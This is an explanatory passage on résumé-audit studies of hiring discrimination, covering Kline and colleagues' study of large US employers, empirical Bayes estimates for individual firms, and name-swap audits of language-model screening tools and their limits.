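Kline and colleagues designed their study to identify which employers discriminate. They chose 108 large companies, mostly from the Fortune 500, and applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each, every one in a different county. They sent each job up to four pairs of applications, and in each pair one application had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. They sent 83,643 applications in all, starting in October 2019 and finishing after Covid vaccines had become widespread.

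Employers contacted 25.1 percent of the white applicants within 30 days and 23.0 percent of the Black applicants. The gap varied between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points after allowing for chance. The 20 percent of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

The average gap between men and women was close to zero, but the standard deviation between companies was 2.7 points. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and a study that reported only the average would have missed both kinds of discrimination.

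The concentration is relevant to another of Heckman's criticisms, that audits measure discrimination at the average firm, although the marginal firm determines how much discrimination workers face in the market. If Black workers can find jobs at the less biased companies, the average gap overstates what they lose. But they can do so only if they know which companies to avoid and the less biased ones have enough vacancies.

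The average gap is small enough for unequal spreads to matter. In the simple normal model, a single threshold would produce the whole gap if employers saw 9 percent less variation among Black applicants than among white ones. If they saw more variation among Black applicants, as early theories of statistical discrimination supposed, the gap would understate the difference in thresholds. Unequal spreads explain the differences between companies less convincingly, because employers would have to hold quite different beliefs about the same applicants.

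The racial gap was smaller at more profitable companies, at federal contractors and at companies where callbacks came from a few central phone numbers. It hardly varied with the outside firm that ran a company's hiring website, so Kline and colleagues thought screening algorithms were unlikely to explain the differences between companies. The study could not detect bias at interviews or later in hiring, and its results may not apply to applicants with much stronger or weaker qualifications.

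### How certain a finding about one firm can be

The estimated racial gap for a company that received 1,000 applications is rather noisy. If the replies were independent, its standard error would be about 2.7 points, larger than the true variation between companies. Comparing applicants for the same job reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. The companies with the largest measured gaps will therefore include some whose gaps were inflated by chance.

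Kline and colleagues used *empirical Bayes* methods, which estimate how gaps are distributed across all the companies and use that distribution to adjust each company's figure. In a simplified version with normal distributions, a company with a measured gap of 6 points and a standard error of 2.7 would get an adjusted estimate of about 3.4 points, and the rest of its measured gap would probably be due to chance.

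"Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers" concluded that 23 companies discriminated against Black applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of false findings to 5 percent, or about one of the 23. A company-wide gap need not mean that every branch discriminates. The paper estimated that discrimination occurred in at least 20 percent of the jobs at these companies.

*A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) named and graded 97 of the employers. Using four grades limited the chance of ranking a random pair of companies in the wrong order to 5 percent, while still capturing nearly half of the variation in racial gaps. A full ranking from 1 to 97 would have looked more informative but contained many more errors.

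Findings about individual employers can be much less certain than they look. Kline and Walters analyzed job applications in Mexico City and estimated that an employer who called back one woman and no men had at least a 74 percent chance of discriminating against men. In *Reasonable Uncertainty*, Gu, Ignatiadis and Shaikh (2025) allowed for sampling error, and that lower limit fell to 2 percent. For employers who called back four women and no men, it fell only from 97 to 88 percent.

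Each employer received only a few applications, so very different distributions of bias could have produced the same callbacks. The result does not apply directly to the American companies, where the researchers could pool hundreds of applications per company. But it is a good reason to ask for a margin of error with any estimate of the probability that a particular employer discriminates.

A government agency choosing companies to investigate must also make many comparisons at once. It may have to choose between a company with a large but noisy gap and one with a smaller, better established gap. Petrou-Zeniou (2026), in *Uncertainty in Compound Decisions*, shows that margins of error that are valid for one unit at a time can fail badly in such comparisons, and develops wider ones that hold for all the comparisons together. The main application is to choosing Seattle neighbourhoods where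 poor children do well later in life. At the usual level of confidence, the data show that someone who knew the true distribution of neighbourhood effects would choose 9 percent of the neighbourhoods and reject 44 percent. The data don't settle the other 47 percent. An agency might similarly find a short list of companies it should clearly investigate and a long list about which it can't be sure.

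### Swapping names in a language model's input

An auditor can run the same experiment on a language model that screens applications. The auditor submits an application, changes only the name, submits it again and compares the scores. This is much cheaper than writing to employers and doesn't waste recruiters' time, so the auditor can repeat it thousands of times.

If the model receives only what the auditor submits, the auditor knows everything that could have influenced the score. Any difference in score between matched applications must then come from the name, apart from random variation, which repetition averages out. The auditor can also submit applications at every level of quality and see whether the gap changes sign, instead of relying on Neumark's assumptions to infer this. The result doesn't depend on who happened to apply, unlike the selection-rate ratios that New York City requires.

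The comparison shows the effect of the name on those files, with that model and those instructions, but not why the name matters. A name can suggest class, age or nationality as well as race, so an auditor should use many names for each group. Kline and colleagues found no significant differences in callbacks between first names of the same race and sex. If the screening tool also searches the web for applicants, the auditor no longer controls all of the input, because an invented person has no history to find.

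How many decisions a name changes depends on how many applications score near the cut-off. Imagine a tool that scores applications from 0 to 100 and recommends those with at least 60. An auditor submits each of 1,000 applications under two names, and the second name lowers every score by two points. If 30 applications scored 60 or 61 under the first name, the second name changes 30 decisions. If all had scored above 70, it would have changed none, and an auditor who recorded only decisions would have reported that the name had no effect. The auditor should therefore compare scores and include plenty of applications near the cut-off.

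### What identical scores leave open

A tool that deletes the name before scoring will pass every name-swap audit. It may still underrate one group's real applicants, because real applications differ in more than names. Suppose career gaps predict performance differently for men and women, perhaps because women's gaps are more often for childcare. If equal numbers of men and women have gaps, and the tool gives everyone with a gap the average chance of success, it will underrate applicants with gaps from whichever group performs better after them.

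| | Men who would succeed | Women who would succeed | Tool's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No career gap | 70% | 70% | 70 |
| Career gap | 45% | 65% | 55 |

With a cut-off of 60, the tool rejects every applicant with a gap, including women who have a 65 percent chance of doing the job well. Swapping a man's name for a woman's doesn't change the result, so the audit finds no bias. But the scores are not calibrated by group, and the single cut-off rejects these women even though they meet the standard.

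Now suppose the tool used the name to infer the applicant's sex and gave women with gaps 65 and men with gaps 45. Its scores would be calibrated, but swapping a male name for a female one on an application with a gap would change the score by 20 points. The tool would therefore pass the calibration check but fail the name-swap check.

The wording of real applications can also differ between groups, as it did in the recommendation letters in Bohren and colleagues' experiment, and a swap leaves that difference unchanged. An auditor could swap such details as well. Removing a career gap from the hypothetical files would raise their scores by 15 points. But to judge whether 15 points is too many, the auditor has to know how much worse people with career gaps perform, and whether that differs between men and women. Fictitious applicants never start work, so the auditor needs performance records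 from real ones.
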